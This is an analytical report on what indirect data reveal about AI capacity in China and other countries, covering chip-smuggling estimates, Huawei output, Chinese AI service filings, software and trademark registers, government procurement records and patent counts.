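Nanos and colleagues wrote in December 2026 that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. Gigawatts measure the electrical power chips need, so comparing this figure with Epoch's requires converting it first.

OpenAI's data centres give a rough rate for converting gigawatts to H100e. They had a capacity of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch converts to about 1.7 million H100e. At that rate, 1.5 gigawatts is about 1.3 million H100e, which is twice Epoch's median but within its range. If the 1.5 gigawatts covers only the chips, and not cooling and other equipment, the estimate roughly doubles to 2.7 million, well above the range.

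The SemiAnalysis figure is also almost a year newer. Smuggling grew quickly between 2024 and 2025, so a total of 1.3 million by late 2026 would fit Epoch's estimate quite well. But SemiAnalysis gives no margin of error and relies partly on private sources that outsiders can't check. Its figure is a reason to take the upper half of Epoch's range seriously, but not to replace Epoch's estimate.

### Rules and enforcement in late 2026

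The US licensing rule of 19 November covers Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. WireScreen's *The Malaysia–Hong Kong–Russia Chip Pipeline* notes that the rule followed reports linking China's imports of restricted chips to companies in Malaysia and Singapore.

The market reacted quickly, in part before the rule came out. *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported on 13 November that banks had halted about half of all financing deals for planned data centres in Malaysia. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia has told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to the four South-east Asian countries, and that some data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips.

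Malaysia has required permits since 2025 for exporting American AI chips or moving them through the country. In October it seized 30 servers that had been declared as electrical components, according to Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026). Customs officers had seized another 72 servers in June. If every server held eight chips, the two seizures come to about 800 chips, less than 0.2 percent of the number that Epoch estimates were smuggled in 2024 and 2025. Seizures are evidence that chips are smuggled, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

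In one case, the server maker Gigabyte said that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai had originally gone to Malaysia (TechSpot, *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped*, 2026).

The crackdown will make the trade data harder to interpret. If the Malaysian gap shrinks in 2027, smuggling may have fallen or moved to countries whose records analysts aren't watching yet.

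### Huawei's output

China could in principle make up for lost imports with its own chips. Huawei, its leading chip designer, overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of new AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed. This was partly because official Nvidia sales had paused.

Huawei is still far behind Nvidia worldwide. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei will make about 1.5 million chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's roughly 6 million. Huawei's best chip of the year, the Ascend 950, is half as fast as Nvidia's H100 and about a seventh as fast as its B300. Multiplying the gaps in chip count and speed, they find that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia.

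If every Huawei chip were an Ascend 950, the year's output would be 750,000 H100e, slightly more than Epoch's median estimate for all the chips smuggled through 2025. Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100e of Google's TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

SMIC, which makes Huawei's chips, can't pack transistors as densely as Nvidia's manufacturer, TSMC, because export controls keep the necessary machines out of China. Huawei plans to compensate by linking as many as 8,192 chips into one system, but Somala and Bye expect it to stay about four years behind through 2030. Epoch AI thinks that without foreign memory chips, Huawei's output could fall to around 1 percent of Nvidia's by 2028.

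Large Chinese data centres show the same gap. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

If the world's stock of computing power triples again in 2026, from 20 million to 60 million H100e, Huawei will supply less than 2 percent of the increase. Huawei's chips alone would increase China's computing power by more than half, but China's share of the world total would still fall unless it also obtained a lot of foreign hardware.

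### Chips rented abroad

Grunewald explains that before the November rule, Chinese companies could generally rent chips abroad legally, provided that neither the chips' owner nor its parent company had its headquarters in China. Megaspeed, for example, bought Nvidia servers, installed them in South-east Asia and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms.

None of the three national estimates counts chips that Chinese developers rent abroad as Chinese. The ownership estimate assigns them to the cloud company, and the other two assign them to the country where they are located. Epoch's smuggling estimate also excludes them because nobody moved them into China. Analysts measuring the computing power available to Chinese developers have to add these chips separately.

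The amount of rented computing power is hard to estimate because rental contracts are private. Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If that was already true at the end of 2025, and Epoch's median estimate for smuggling is right, rented chips came to roughly 250,000 to 400,000 H100e. China's share by access would then have been 10 or 11 percent, about twice the share its companies owned on paper. One large contract can shift these estimates. The 36,000 B200 chips that ByteDance planned to use in Malaysia would equal about 90,000 H100e.

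Since new rules can cut off access quickly, a forecast for 2027 should treat the rented part as far less certain than the rest.

### How much goes to frontier models

National totals include every AI chip, but most of these chips are not used by frontier AI developers. Epoch estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 10 to 15 percent of what was operating worldwide. Anthropic probably had more than 1 million and xAI 600,000 to 700,000. The frontier laboratories inside Google and Meta may together have used about 15 percent of the world total, though Epoch is much less sure of that estimate. The five developers combined probably had less than half of the world total.

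Even these figures overstate the computing power used to make new models, because they include the chips used to answer customers' questions. The rest of the world's chips are used for many kinds of work, such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media feeds, running open-weight models, generating images and serving thousands of smaller companies that rent them from cloud providers.

Ownership data are particularly misleading at the company level. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so Epoch's ownership estimate attributes it to Microsoft, Amazon, Google and others. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with computing power equivalent to about 300,000 H100 chips, from its rival xAI.

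At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone was using more computing power than all Chinese companies legally owned, and about as much as China had when smuggled chips are included. Chinese developers share that stock with every other Chinese user of AI chips. The five leading American developers get under half of the world's stock. If Chinese frontier laboratories get the same fraction of China's, together they had less than 900,000 H100e, not counting what they rent abroad.

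The leading laboratories' share of the world's computing power is likely to rise. OpenAI's computing power has been quadrupling every year, while the world total has roughly tripled each year. Epoch calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20 percent of the total and kept quadrupling, they would reach 40 percent in about two and a half years. National totals would then reflect frontier development more closely than they do now, but they still wouldn't show how well computing power predicts a model's quality.

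## Registers of AI models, devices and trademarks

A registration is a record that someone creates because the law requires it or because they want protection or another benefit. Registers often name individual products, including software that never passes through customs, so they cover some of what trade data miss. But a total means little unless the analyst knows who has to register, what counts as one entry and whether anyone removes old entries.

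China's count of generative AI services rose from 64 at the end of 2023 to 1,245 by 31 October 2026, but this growth does not necessarily mean that the quality of Chinese models improved.

### Who has to file in China

China's interim rules on generative AI took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt companies and universities that develop or use a model without offering it to the public, according to the English text in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" must complete a security assessment and a filing procedure.

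Officials read that phrase more broadly than its wording suggests. Bit Wise's 2024 article *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, based partly on interviews with Chinese lawyers, found that the phrase generally covers all chatbots and image generators open to the public, and perhaps some products meant only for businesses.

Services enter the official counts in one of two ways. A company files with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, if it developed its own model, fine-tuned someone else's or runs a model on its own machines. If its application simply calls a model that has already completed filing, the company registers the application with a local office instead. (This account of the boundary comes from a consultancy's guide, AppInChina's *What is China’s AIGC Filing?*)

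Suppose two travel agencies want a chatbot based on the same open-weight DeepSeek model. One pays DeepSeek for access and registers its application. The other downloads the model, fine-tunes it and runs it on its own servers, so it has to file. That filing adds one to China's total of filed services, although neither agency could have built the model.

A firm can also hold several entries. Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, was among the companies with newly filed services in the second quarter of 2025, according to MLex (2025). Xiaomi appeared again in July 2026, when the CAC listed seven services that run on phones.

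Some double entries come from a separate, older register, in which China has required companies to list certain algorithms, such as those that recommend videos, since 2022. The lawyers 解, 任 and 周 (2026) explain in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* that, under China's rules on synthetic media, both the firm that offers a service and the firm that supplies the technology must register. Baidu therefore entered its ERNIE model twice, once for its consumer app and once for its business products. Bit Wise describes the older procedure as largely a formality, while the newer filing involves repeated tests by the authorities. An analyst who mixed the two registers would count many products more than once.

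The developer need not be Chinese, either. The seven phone services included Apple's and Samsung's, according to *Apple Intelligence ofrecerá servicios de IA para móviles en China* (2026). Apple filed through a Shanghai subsidiary and reportedly trained a model for the Chinese market with Alibaba's help. Tate (2026), in *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China*, reports that Baidu is also a partner. Analysts could reasonably assign Apple's service to the United States or to China, depending on whether they classify it by seller or by model.

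In November Apple completed a filing to extend Apple Intelligence to tablets and laptops (*Apple智能新增平板和笔记本场景备案，国行覆盖范围扩大* (2026)). If the CAC treats that as a new filing rather than a change to the old one, a single product will count twice.

### The counts since 2023

| End of | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | not available |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
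| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| February 2026 | 796 | 481 |
| April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The October totals come from the regulator's notice, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). They replace the June figures of 988 and 598.

The earlier totals come from reports of previous notices. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives the totals for the end of 2025 and the additions during that year, and subtracting the additions from the totals gives the 2024 row. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) has the February totals, and a later entry there has the additions for March and April. Yicai, a business news outlet, quoted the regulator's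 June figures in *国家网信办：截至6月30日累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026) and its August figures in *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026).

In 2026 each new total equals the previous one plus the additions, although the rules allow providers to cancel a filing and some of the more than a thousand services have probably closed. The total therefore seems to count all filings ever completed, rather than services still running.

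The series is regular, so it is easy to forecast. If the CAC accepts as many services in November and December as it did in September and October, the total will be 1,378 at the end of 2026. This year's notices have appeared ten to twenty days after each two-month period ended, so the figure should be out in January.

Registered applications are now growing faster than filed services. Local offices registered 46 applications in January and February and 224 in September and October, while new filings rose from 48 to 133 over the same periods. Each registered application uses a model that someone has already filed, so this suggests that Chinese firms are building more products on existing models. For the same reason, the combined total of 2,200 from the two columns is not a count of Chinese models.

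### Why the growth isn't growth in frontier ability

Companies give the CAC a list of blocked keywords, a set of test questions and accounts that officials can use to try the service. Bit Wise's sources agreed that the tests focus on whether the content is politically and otherwise acceptable. The safety standard that supports filing, translated by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, also sets out safety baselines. The CAC does not test how capable a model is, so a weak model that reliably avoids forbidden subjects can pass sooner than a strong one that needs several more rounds of tuning.

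The filers include both technology companies and companies from other industries. DeepSeek and Baidu's Ernie Bot were on the list by March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The delivery company Shunfeng joined the list in the following three months. Each service counts as one, so a model near the frontier adds the same amount to the total as a delivery company's assistant.

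The CAC's register captures few improvements to existing models. In September and October the CAC recorded a change to just one filed service, although Chinese laboratories release new versions far more often. If DeepSeek doubled its model's score on a difficult test, the number of filed services might not change.

Faster processing can also raise the count. Beijing's internet office gives companies one-to-one guidance and has cut the average filing time to two months, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). The city had 216 filed models by late February, about 27 percent of the national total. City officials have a motive to encourage filings, since Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) presents the number as an achievement. Some of the 2024 increase was probably a backlog, because the duty to file was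 new and many firms already had products.

The register also omits many models. In May 2024 the Chinese outlet 36kr counted 305 models in China, of which about 45 percent had completed filing. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have planned to offer them to the public. The regulator publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many of the unregistered models were submitted.

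Later evidence points to a much larger market outside the register. By July 2026 the authorities had acted against more than 14,000 AI products in a campaign against rule-breaking, according to the law firm Merits & Tree's newsletter, *人工智能月刊* (2026). That is about nine times the number of filed services and registered applications at the end of June. Many of the 14,000 may have broken rules other than the duty to file, and some may have been tiny, but the gap still makes it hard to treat the register as a complete count of Chinese AI products.

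Filings are more useful as evidence of deployment, because they show that firms in many industries want to offer generative AI to the public and are willing to go through an inspection to do so. The individual entries may be more informative than the total. Applications must display the name and filing number of the model they use, so a researcher could collect those labels to find out which few models most Chinese applications depend on.

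#### No American equivalent

The United States has no national register of generative AI services, so it has no figure to compare with 1,245. Entering zero in an index would be wrong, and if the entry is left blank, someone usually fills it in later with a guess.

The US government completed an evaluation framework for advanced models in August 2026, but it is voluntary, according to 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报* (2026), a Chinese industry newsletter. A list of models evaluated under it would probably contain a few powerful systems and no chatbots from parcel companies. China's register would have hundreds more entries than that list, simply because the two governments ask different firms to submit models.

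Counting AI companies instead would not avoid the problem, because even counts within China are far apart. The same newsletter quotes a state research institute's figure of just over 6,600 AI companies in June 2026. MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026* reports 55,000 new generative AI companies in six months. New companies can't outnumber all existing ones eight to one, so the two counts must use very different definitions. A likely explanation is that many new firms mention AI in describing their planned business, while the institute counts only those it considers part of the AI industry.

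### Registers of devices and software

Other registers have the same problem in different forms, because each one attracts the entries that its rules reward.

| Register | Why firms enter | One entry | Old entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| US list of AI-enabled medical devices | Permission to sell in the United States | One authorization | No sign of whether the device is still on sale |
| Russian register of domestic software | Preference in state purchasing and tax relief | One program | The ministry can remove them |
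| Chinese software copyright | Proof of ownership, tax benefits and access to app stores | One program or version | Annual totals count only new registrations |
| EU database of high-risk AI systems | A legal duty, once it applies | One system | Marked if withdrawn or recalled |

#### American medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) compiles its list of AI-enabled devices from those it has authorized, mainly by searching their public summaries for AI-related terms. The list had about 1,250 entries in July 2025. The agency had been adding more than 200 a year, so the total in late 2026 is probably above 1,500. About three-quarters of the devices are for radiology, such as software that marks a possible stroke on a CT scan.

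This is better evidence that a product does a specific job than a Chinese filing is. But most devices get on the list because their makers show that they are about as safe and effective as one already on the market, which favors products that resemble older ones. Makers often need a new authorization after a major change, so one product line can have several entries.

The list also covers products that companies from any country may sell in the United States. GE HealthCare, an American company, and Siemens Healthineers, a German one, are among those with the most entries, and Israeli, Japanese and Chinese firms are on it too. Differences in length between this list and another country's would mainly reflect differences between the two regulators. To compare countries, an analyst could sort the entries by the location of each company's headquarters, while allowing for American firms being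 more likely to seek American approval.

#### Russian software

Russia's register of domestic software, which opened in 2016, has more than 20,000 programs. Most are ordinary business software rather than AI. Government bodies generally have to prefer registered programs to foreign ones, and sales of licences for registered programs are exempt from value-added tax.

To qualify for the register, a program needs a majority-Russian owner who doesn't send too much of the licence revenue abroad. These conditions cover ownership and payments, not performance. Because an open-weight model costs nothing to license, a Russian firm could in principle build a product around a Chinese one without breaching the limit on foreign payments, and the product would then be registered as domestic software.

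The total can rise because of sanctions or a tax change, even if Russian programmers are no more productive, and it can fall when the ministry removes programs that no longer meet the conditions. It is therefore good evidence of import substitution (replacing foreign products with domestic ones) but very weak evidence of AI capability.

#### Chinese software copyright

China recorded about 2.8 million software copyright registrations in 2024. Programmers own the copyright in their code without registering it, but a registration certificate can help a company qualify as a high-technology enterprise, which lowers its corporate income tax rate from 25 to 15 percent. Many Chinese app stores also ask for a certificate before they list an app.

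Applicants normally submit the first 30 and last 30 pages of their source code. Nobody checks whether the program is new, good or popular, and a company can register successive versions of it. Any count of AI software within the 2.8 million registrations depends on the titles and descriptions that applicants choose. Now that language models can write 60 pages of working code in minutes, the number of registrations could rise sharply without any change in what Chinese firms can build.

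#### The EU database

The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers. The database should eventually be more informative than China's totals, because providers must state where a system is available and whether they have withdrawn it. But a July 2026 amendment postponed the rules for these systems until December 2027, so few providers have reason to register yet. A small number of entries in 2026 or early 2027 will not mean that Europe has little high-risk AI.

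Later counts will also need careful interpretation. The classification depends on how people use a system, so a simple program for sorting CVs qualifies but a frontier chatbot may not. American and Chinese providers selling in Europe will have to register alongside European ones. Police and migration systems will go into a section that the public can't see.

### AI trademarks

Companies file trademarks to protect the names and logos of things they sell or plan to sell, so trademarks may indicate new products, including services without a patentable invention. Banks and retailers file them, as do technology firms, and trademark offices publish the records quickly.

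Each trademark application describes the goods and services that the mark will cover. *Measuring AI Innovation with Trademark Data* (Castaldi, Castellacci and colleagues, 2026) searches these descriptions for AI terms. One example is CVskiller, a service that uses AI to evaluate the skills in job applicants' CVs.

The team started from a list of keywords that earlier researchers had gathered from experts at the OECD and several intellectual property offices. They removed terms such as "logistic regression", a standard statistical method that few people would now call AI, and added newer terms using chatbots, dictionaries of related words and newspaper articles. A trademark counts as AI if its description for any product class contains at least one keyword, such as "neural network" or "driverless".

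To check the method, the team had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, classify EU trademarks from 1996 to 2024. Its classifications matched those from the keyword list in 99 percent of cases, but AI trademarks are so rare that chance alone would produce roughly 96 percent agreement. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement.

The team also read 200 trademarks on which the two methods disagreed and judged the keyword list right in 81 percent of them and, by implication, GPT-4o-mini right in the other 19 percent. This is fairly good evidence for the keyword list, but the sample excludes trademarks that both methods misclassified.

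#### Italian firms

Castaldi and colleagues applied the method to Italian companies' filings at the EU trademark office between 2014 and 2023 and compared them with filings at the European Patent Office. They found 215 firms with AI trademarks and 35 with AI patents, but only four with both.

Fewer than ten Italian firms a year filed AI trademarks at first. After 2018 the number grew to nearly 60, or about 3 percent of all Italian firms filing trademarks that year. The number filing AI patents stayed roughly flat. An analyst using only patents would have missed the growth and most of the firms.

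| Share of firms | With AI trademarks | With AI patents |
|---|---|---|
| Digital services | 35% | 17% |
| Advanced manufacturing | 18% | 31% |
| Professional services | 19% | 20% |
| Trade | 15% | 11% |

The two groups differ because patents and trademarks have different legal tests. A patent requires a new technical invention, which suits a chipmaker or machine builder. A software consultancy that adapts an existing model for accountants may have nothing to patent, but it has a product name to protect. Companies may also keep an invention secret, or skip the patent to reach the market quickly.

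The most active filers show that AI trademark counts are a poor measure of research ability. Mundys, whose main business is motorways and airports, had the most AI trademarks of any firm in the data, with 14, and all of its trademarks counted as AI. Acea Energia, an energy supplier, had 13, and Techno, which makes electrical connectors, had 11. These firms may well be using AI in their products. But a trademark counts as AI if one keyword appears anywhere in a long description, and lawyers have good reason to list more services than a company will ever offer.

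The two leading AI patent applicants have 220 AI patents between them, but in the data only one firm in the sample filed AI patents in more than one year. If this were correct, at least one of the two would have filed more than a hundred in a single year and none in any other. An error in matching patents to firms or dates seems more likely, and it could also have hidden some firms that file both patents and trademarks.

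The small overlap may also be partly specific to Italy. Castaldi and colleagues point out that the country may lack the kind of large AI company that both invents technology and sells products based on it. Older research found some overlap in other countries, though firms with both were still very rare.

Ranking countries by AI trademarks is misleading without adjusting for where firms file. An Italian company has more reason to seek protection in Europe than an American company that sells only at home, so counts from the EU office favour European firms. The counts are better used to compare industries within one country or to follow one office over time, with a fixed list of keywords. Adding new AI terms to the list would itself raise the count.

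## Government purchasing records

A government purchasing record shows that someone wanted to buy something, whereas a company can register a product that nobody wants. The record often also gives the buyer's name, the purpose and the price. Analysts have used Chinese records to trace restricted chips to particular universities and to study what the army wants from AI. The records are much less useful for estimating totals, because nobody outside the government knows what share of its purchases it publishes.

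### From plan to use

| Stage | Usual public record in China | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | Notice of procurement intent | A buyer expects to need something |
| Tender | Open tender or request for quotations | The buyer asked suppliers for it |
| Award | Winning-bid announcement | The buyer chose a supplier, usually at a stated price |
| Delivery | Rarely any | The goods arrived |
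| Use | Almost never any | The goods do the job |

A tender is weak evidence of a purchase. Baptista reported for Reuters in March 2026 that several Chinese universities had bought Super Micro servers with restricted chips. Two other universities had issued similar tenders, but it was unclear whether they bought anything.

A contract award is stronger evidence because Chinese law, according to Reuters, requires government buyers to check that a supplier can deliver before naming it the winner. But the supplier may still fail to deliver. In 2022 the firm Sitonholy won a contract worth about $117,000 to supply accelerators to a Chinese military cyber unit, and the records don't show whether it delivered them, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*.

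One purchase can also produce several documents. If a buyer announces a plan to buy a server, issues a tender, gets no acceptable bids and issues a second tender, an analyst who counts documents will count the same server three times.

### Buyers, purposes and chips

A tender can identify both an AI chip and its intended user. Customs codes don't identify AI chips, and patents don't show who uses an invention. In May 2025 a Chinese military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics with language models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to McFaul and Bresnick in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a military cyber unit that wanted servers able to run hashcat, a password-cracking program.

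Buyers write these descriptions themselves, and some are vague. For example, a Chinese state telecoms institute ordered four A100s for a "refined communications management platform", a phrase that could describe many different uses.

#### Fifty-six chips

In September 2026, C4ADS reported that Chinese universities and research institutes had procured at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. They were worth $1.7 million, or about $30,000 each. Buyers often included the chips in contracts worth millions of dollars that covered many other products. They also often ordered from regional resellers with no established licence to sell Nvidia equipment.

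The evidence for individual purchases varies. C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips* (2026), a fact sheet on the same research, gives four examples. Only the telecoms institute's order is an awarded contract for a named restricted processor. Two others are awarded contracts for networking equipment and a facial-recognition server. The fourth is a tender, not yet awarded, from Shanghai Maritime University for two A800s and ten RTX 4090 gaming cards. If the 56 include those twelve, more than a fifth of them had been requested but not yet contracted for.

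The larger problem is the C4ADS study's limited coverage. Epoch AI estimates that 466,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 and 2025, more than 8,000 times the C4ADS count. C4ADS searched about six months of records and counted only chips that the documents named. Private companies, which probably buy most smuggled chips, don't have to publish tenders. Even among universities, the number depends on the search, since WireScreen found 54 relevant procurement records over seven months at Tsinghua University alone. The C4ADS study is good evidence that Chinese universities buy restricted chips, but not of how many reach China.

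### What the Chinese military requests and buys

Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has published several studies of purchases by the People's Liberation Army (PLA). In the newest, from April 2026, McFaul and Bresnick report hundreds of requests since 2023 for advanced American-designed AI hardware. Some units wanted to rent it, including one that asked for 10 million core-hours on a supercomputer (one core-hour is one processor core running for an hour) from a supplier that could also provide Nvidia V100s or A100s. McFaul and Bresnick also found requests for systems built on Chinese commercial models, mainly DeepSeek's. They acknowledge that the documents don't show how widely the PLA uses American chips.

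*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. The requests include tools for making and detecting deepfakes, sensors for finding American ships and submarines, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. Most budgets were small, many deadlines were only three to six months, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. Probasco and her co-authors reasonably conclude that the PLA is mostly paying for prototypes and experiments, but they could not tell whether any of the resulting systems worked or entered service.

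In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) used almost the same method and found 2,857 award notices from the same two years. One purchase can produce several requests, and the military may not publish every award, so these counts don't mean that about a third of requests succeed.

The 2,090 notices that give a price total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000. Large contracts can distort such a total. WireScreen found that a military university ordered one computing cluster that cost about $55 million, equal to about a tenth of CSET's two-year total.

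The number of awards between May and December rose 20 percent, from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, although the study reports a 16 percent increase. Their value rose 12.5 percent. The PLA probably bought more, but it may also have published a larger share of its purchases.

McFaul and colleagues examined the 338 organizations that won at least two contracts. About 72 percent were companies that report no state ownership, which the researchers see as a sign that newer firms now play a substantial role. But state-owned firms won more money ($242.9 million, against $100.8 million), and their average contract was more than four times as large.

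CSET's older studies used smaller samples. *Silicon Twist* found that American companies had designed nearly all the AI chips in the military purchase records it studied. *Harnessed Lightning*, from 2021, analysed 343 AI contracts from a sample of more than 66,000 records.

### Police contracts and later software

Researchers can also use purchasing records to study whether government demand makes firms more capable. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, collected almost 3 million Chinese government contracts from 2013 to 2019 and matched them to a list of 7,837 facial-recognition firms. They found 28,023 contracts between these firms and police or other public security agencies. They counted the software each firm later registered with the government.

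The researchers reasoned that a police contract gives a firm access to surveillance video, which it can use to train products for other customers. To separate the effect of the data from the effect of the money, they compared firms with police contracts in places with many surveillance cameras per person to firms with police contracts in places with few. Over three years, firms in the first group developed about two more commercial software products than those in the second. The two groups had followed similar trends before their contracts, which makes it more plausible that the data caused the difference.

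*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that police in places with political unrest bought more facial recognition in the following quarter. The result held when the team used only the unrest that local weather could predict, which helps rule out the explanation that growing cities simply had more protests and larger budgets. Within two years of its first police contract after such unrest, a firm had produced about ten more AI products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Its chance of starting to export also tripled.

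The figure of two is the extra effect of a contract that comes with a lot of data, counting only commercial software, while the figure of ten is the whole effect of winning a contract after unrest and also counts software for the government.

Both studies identify AI contracts by supplier rather than product, so an order for ordinary cameras counts as an AI contract if the seller also makes facial-recognition software. They also count registered products and major upgrades, but these counts are a poor measure of quality. Firms may register more software in the hope of winning more government work, especially where registered products get preference in tenders. The program that sorted products by intended customer was right only about 72 percent of the time, so some software labeled commercial may be for the government.

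This is still better evidence than a count of tenders, because it follows firms over time and has a comparison group. It supports the claim that police demand helped Chinese facial-recognition firms grow before 2020.

### American contracts and AI inventories

American records are better for tracking spending. Federal agencies report most contracts to a central database, and the public site USAspending.gov shows how much they have committed to each supplier, including later changes. A contract's announced value can be far above actual spending. In June 2025 the Defense Department announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million, but it committed only about $2 million at the start.

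The product codes in the database weren't designed to isolate AI, so analysts still have to search the descriptions. Many agencies buy software through resellers, whose names may appear in place of the developer's. The database also omits classified contracts.

Unlike China, the United States also publishes annual inventories in which civilian agencies must list their uses of AI, including each system's purpose and whether it is already operating. The 2024 inventories had more than 1,700 entries, over twice as many as a year earlier, though better reporting explains part of the increase. The inventories are direct evidence of deployment, and they can include tools that an agency built itself rather than bought. But, as in China's register, large and small systems each count as one entry.

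The inventories leave out the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies, while CSET's Chinese datasets cover mainly the military. Comparing the 1,700 American uses with the 2,857 Chinese awards would therefore be meaningless. CSET once judged that the two militaries spent roughly the same on AI, but that estimate relied on assumptions about contracts that neither side publishes, and it predates the current generation of models.

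### Where the counts go wrong

The results of a keyword search depend heavily on which words the analyst chooses. McFaul and colleagues checked project titles against a list that includes "data", "server" and "analysis". They also had a language model judge each notice, and a person decided when the two methods disagreed. This would remove many false matches, but their definition, which excludes medical systems, still covers data collection and anything that "may involve" AI. A stricter definition could give a much lower total.

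Bundling AI hardware with other purchases can make AI spending look too low or too high. The Wire China reports that in late 2022 a military signals-intelligence unit awarded a $354,000 construction contract that included four Nvidia workstations. A search of contract titles would probably miss the workstations, and an analyst who found them and counted the full price would include the building work as AI spending.

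Some buyers also ask for Nvidia chips inside servers from approved Chinese brands, so the purchase looks domestic. Others rent computing time. WireScreen found a rental agreement worth about $2.8 million under which the chips could stay in a commercial data centre, which would leave no delivery to record.

Suppliers have reasons to exaggerate their use of AI. "Intelligentization", the PLA's official term for modernizing with AI, is one of CSET's search terms. A firm that adds the word to the name of an ordinary data system may improve its chances of winning a contract, and it also makes that contract more likely to enter the dataset.

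All these studies omit secret purchases, and the published ones aren't a random sample of all purchases. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA publishes detailed requests partly to reach commercial firms that haven't worked with it before. The public record may therefore overrepresent small experiments relative to large programmes with established suppliers.

Access to the records is also getting worse. The requests behind the 2026 study are no longer online, and the study doesn't cite individual documents because the material is sensitive, so other researchers can't easily check how it interpreted them. If a later study finds fewer tenders, analysts will have to work out whether the army requested less or just published fewer of its requests.

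### Strength or unmet need

Many tenders could mean that a country has a strong AI industry, or that its government lacks what it needs.

There is a good case for reading purchasing records as evidence of AI strength. Buyers usually ask for things they think someone can supply, and 3,789 organizations appeared as bidders in CSET's award notices. The police studies suggest that government orders can make suppliers better. A military unit that asks for a system built on DeepSeek can choose from several capable Chinese models, which it couldn't have done a few years ago.

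On the other hand, a tender is a request for something the buyer doesn't have. Police bought facial recognition after unrest, and CSET thinks the PLA wants AI to help with decisions partly because it doubts its officers' judgment. The evidence of need is clearest for chips. The A100 appears in 177 of WireScreen's records, more than any other model, although the United States has banned its sale to China since October 2022. WireScreen also found failed tenders and shortages. Cheung concludes in *Procurement Documents Reveal AI Chip Workarounds* that export controls imposed "meaningful constraints" until January 2026.

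An Nvidia spokesperson told The Wire China that China has more than enough domestic chips for its military and called the idea that the PLA relies on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs" silly. The published quantities are small, but Nvidia has a commercial interest in looser export controls. Military units also keep asking for banned chips, which would be odd if suitable domestic ones were as plentiful as Nvidia claims.

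China can need American chips and also have strong software firms. To tell which of these a tender reflects, an analyst has to find out what happened to it. If several firms bid and the buyer soon chose one at a normal price, the country can probably supply the product. If the buyer cancelled the tender, repeated it or accepted an older chip, the buyer probably couldn't get what it wanted.

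## What AI patent counts measure

Patents record inventions, so they seem closer to a country's ability to develop AI than purchase orders or customs declarations do. China accounted for about 74 percent of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States for 12 percent, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual collection of AI statistics. But OpenAI held only 35 patent filings in late 2025. Ping An, a Chinese insurance group, had 2,240 inventions in generative AI alone, according to WIPO's *Patent Trends Update in GenAI* (2026). (WIPO is the World Intellectual Property Organization, the UN agency for patents and trademarks.)

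### Applications, grants and families

A patent application is a request for exclusive rights to an invention. The patent office grants a patent only if the applicant convinces an examiner that the invention is new, useful and not obvious. Many applications fail, so counts of applications include ideas that no examiner has accepted.

A patent protects an invention only where an office has granted it, so a company that wants protection in the United States, Japan and China files three applications for one invention. These applications form a patent family, and counting families avoids counting the invention three times. Our World in Data treats a family as granted if any office has granted a document in it, even if other applications in it failed.

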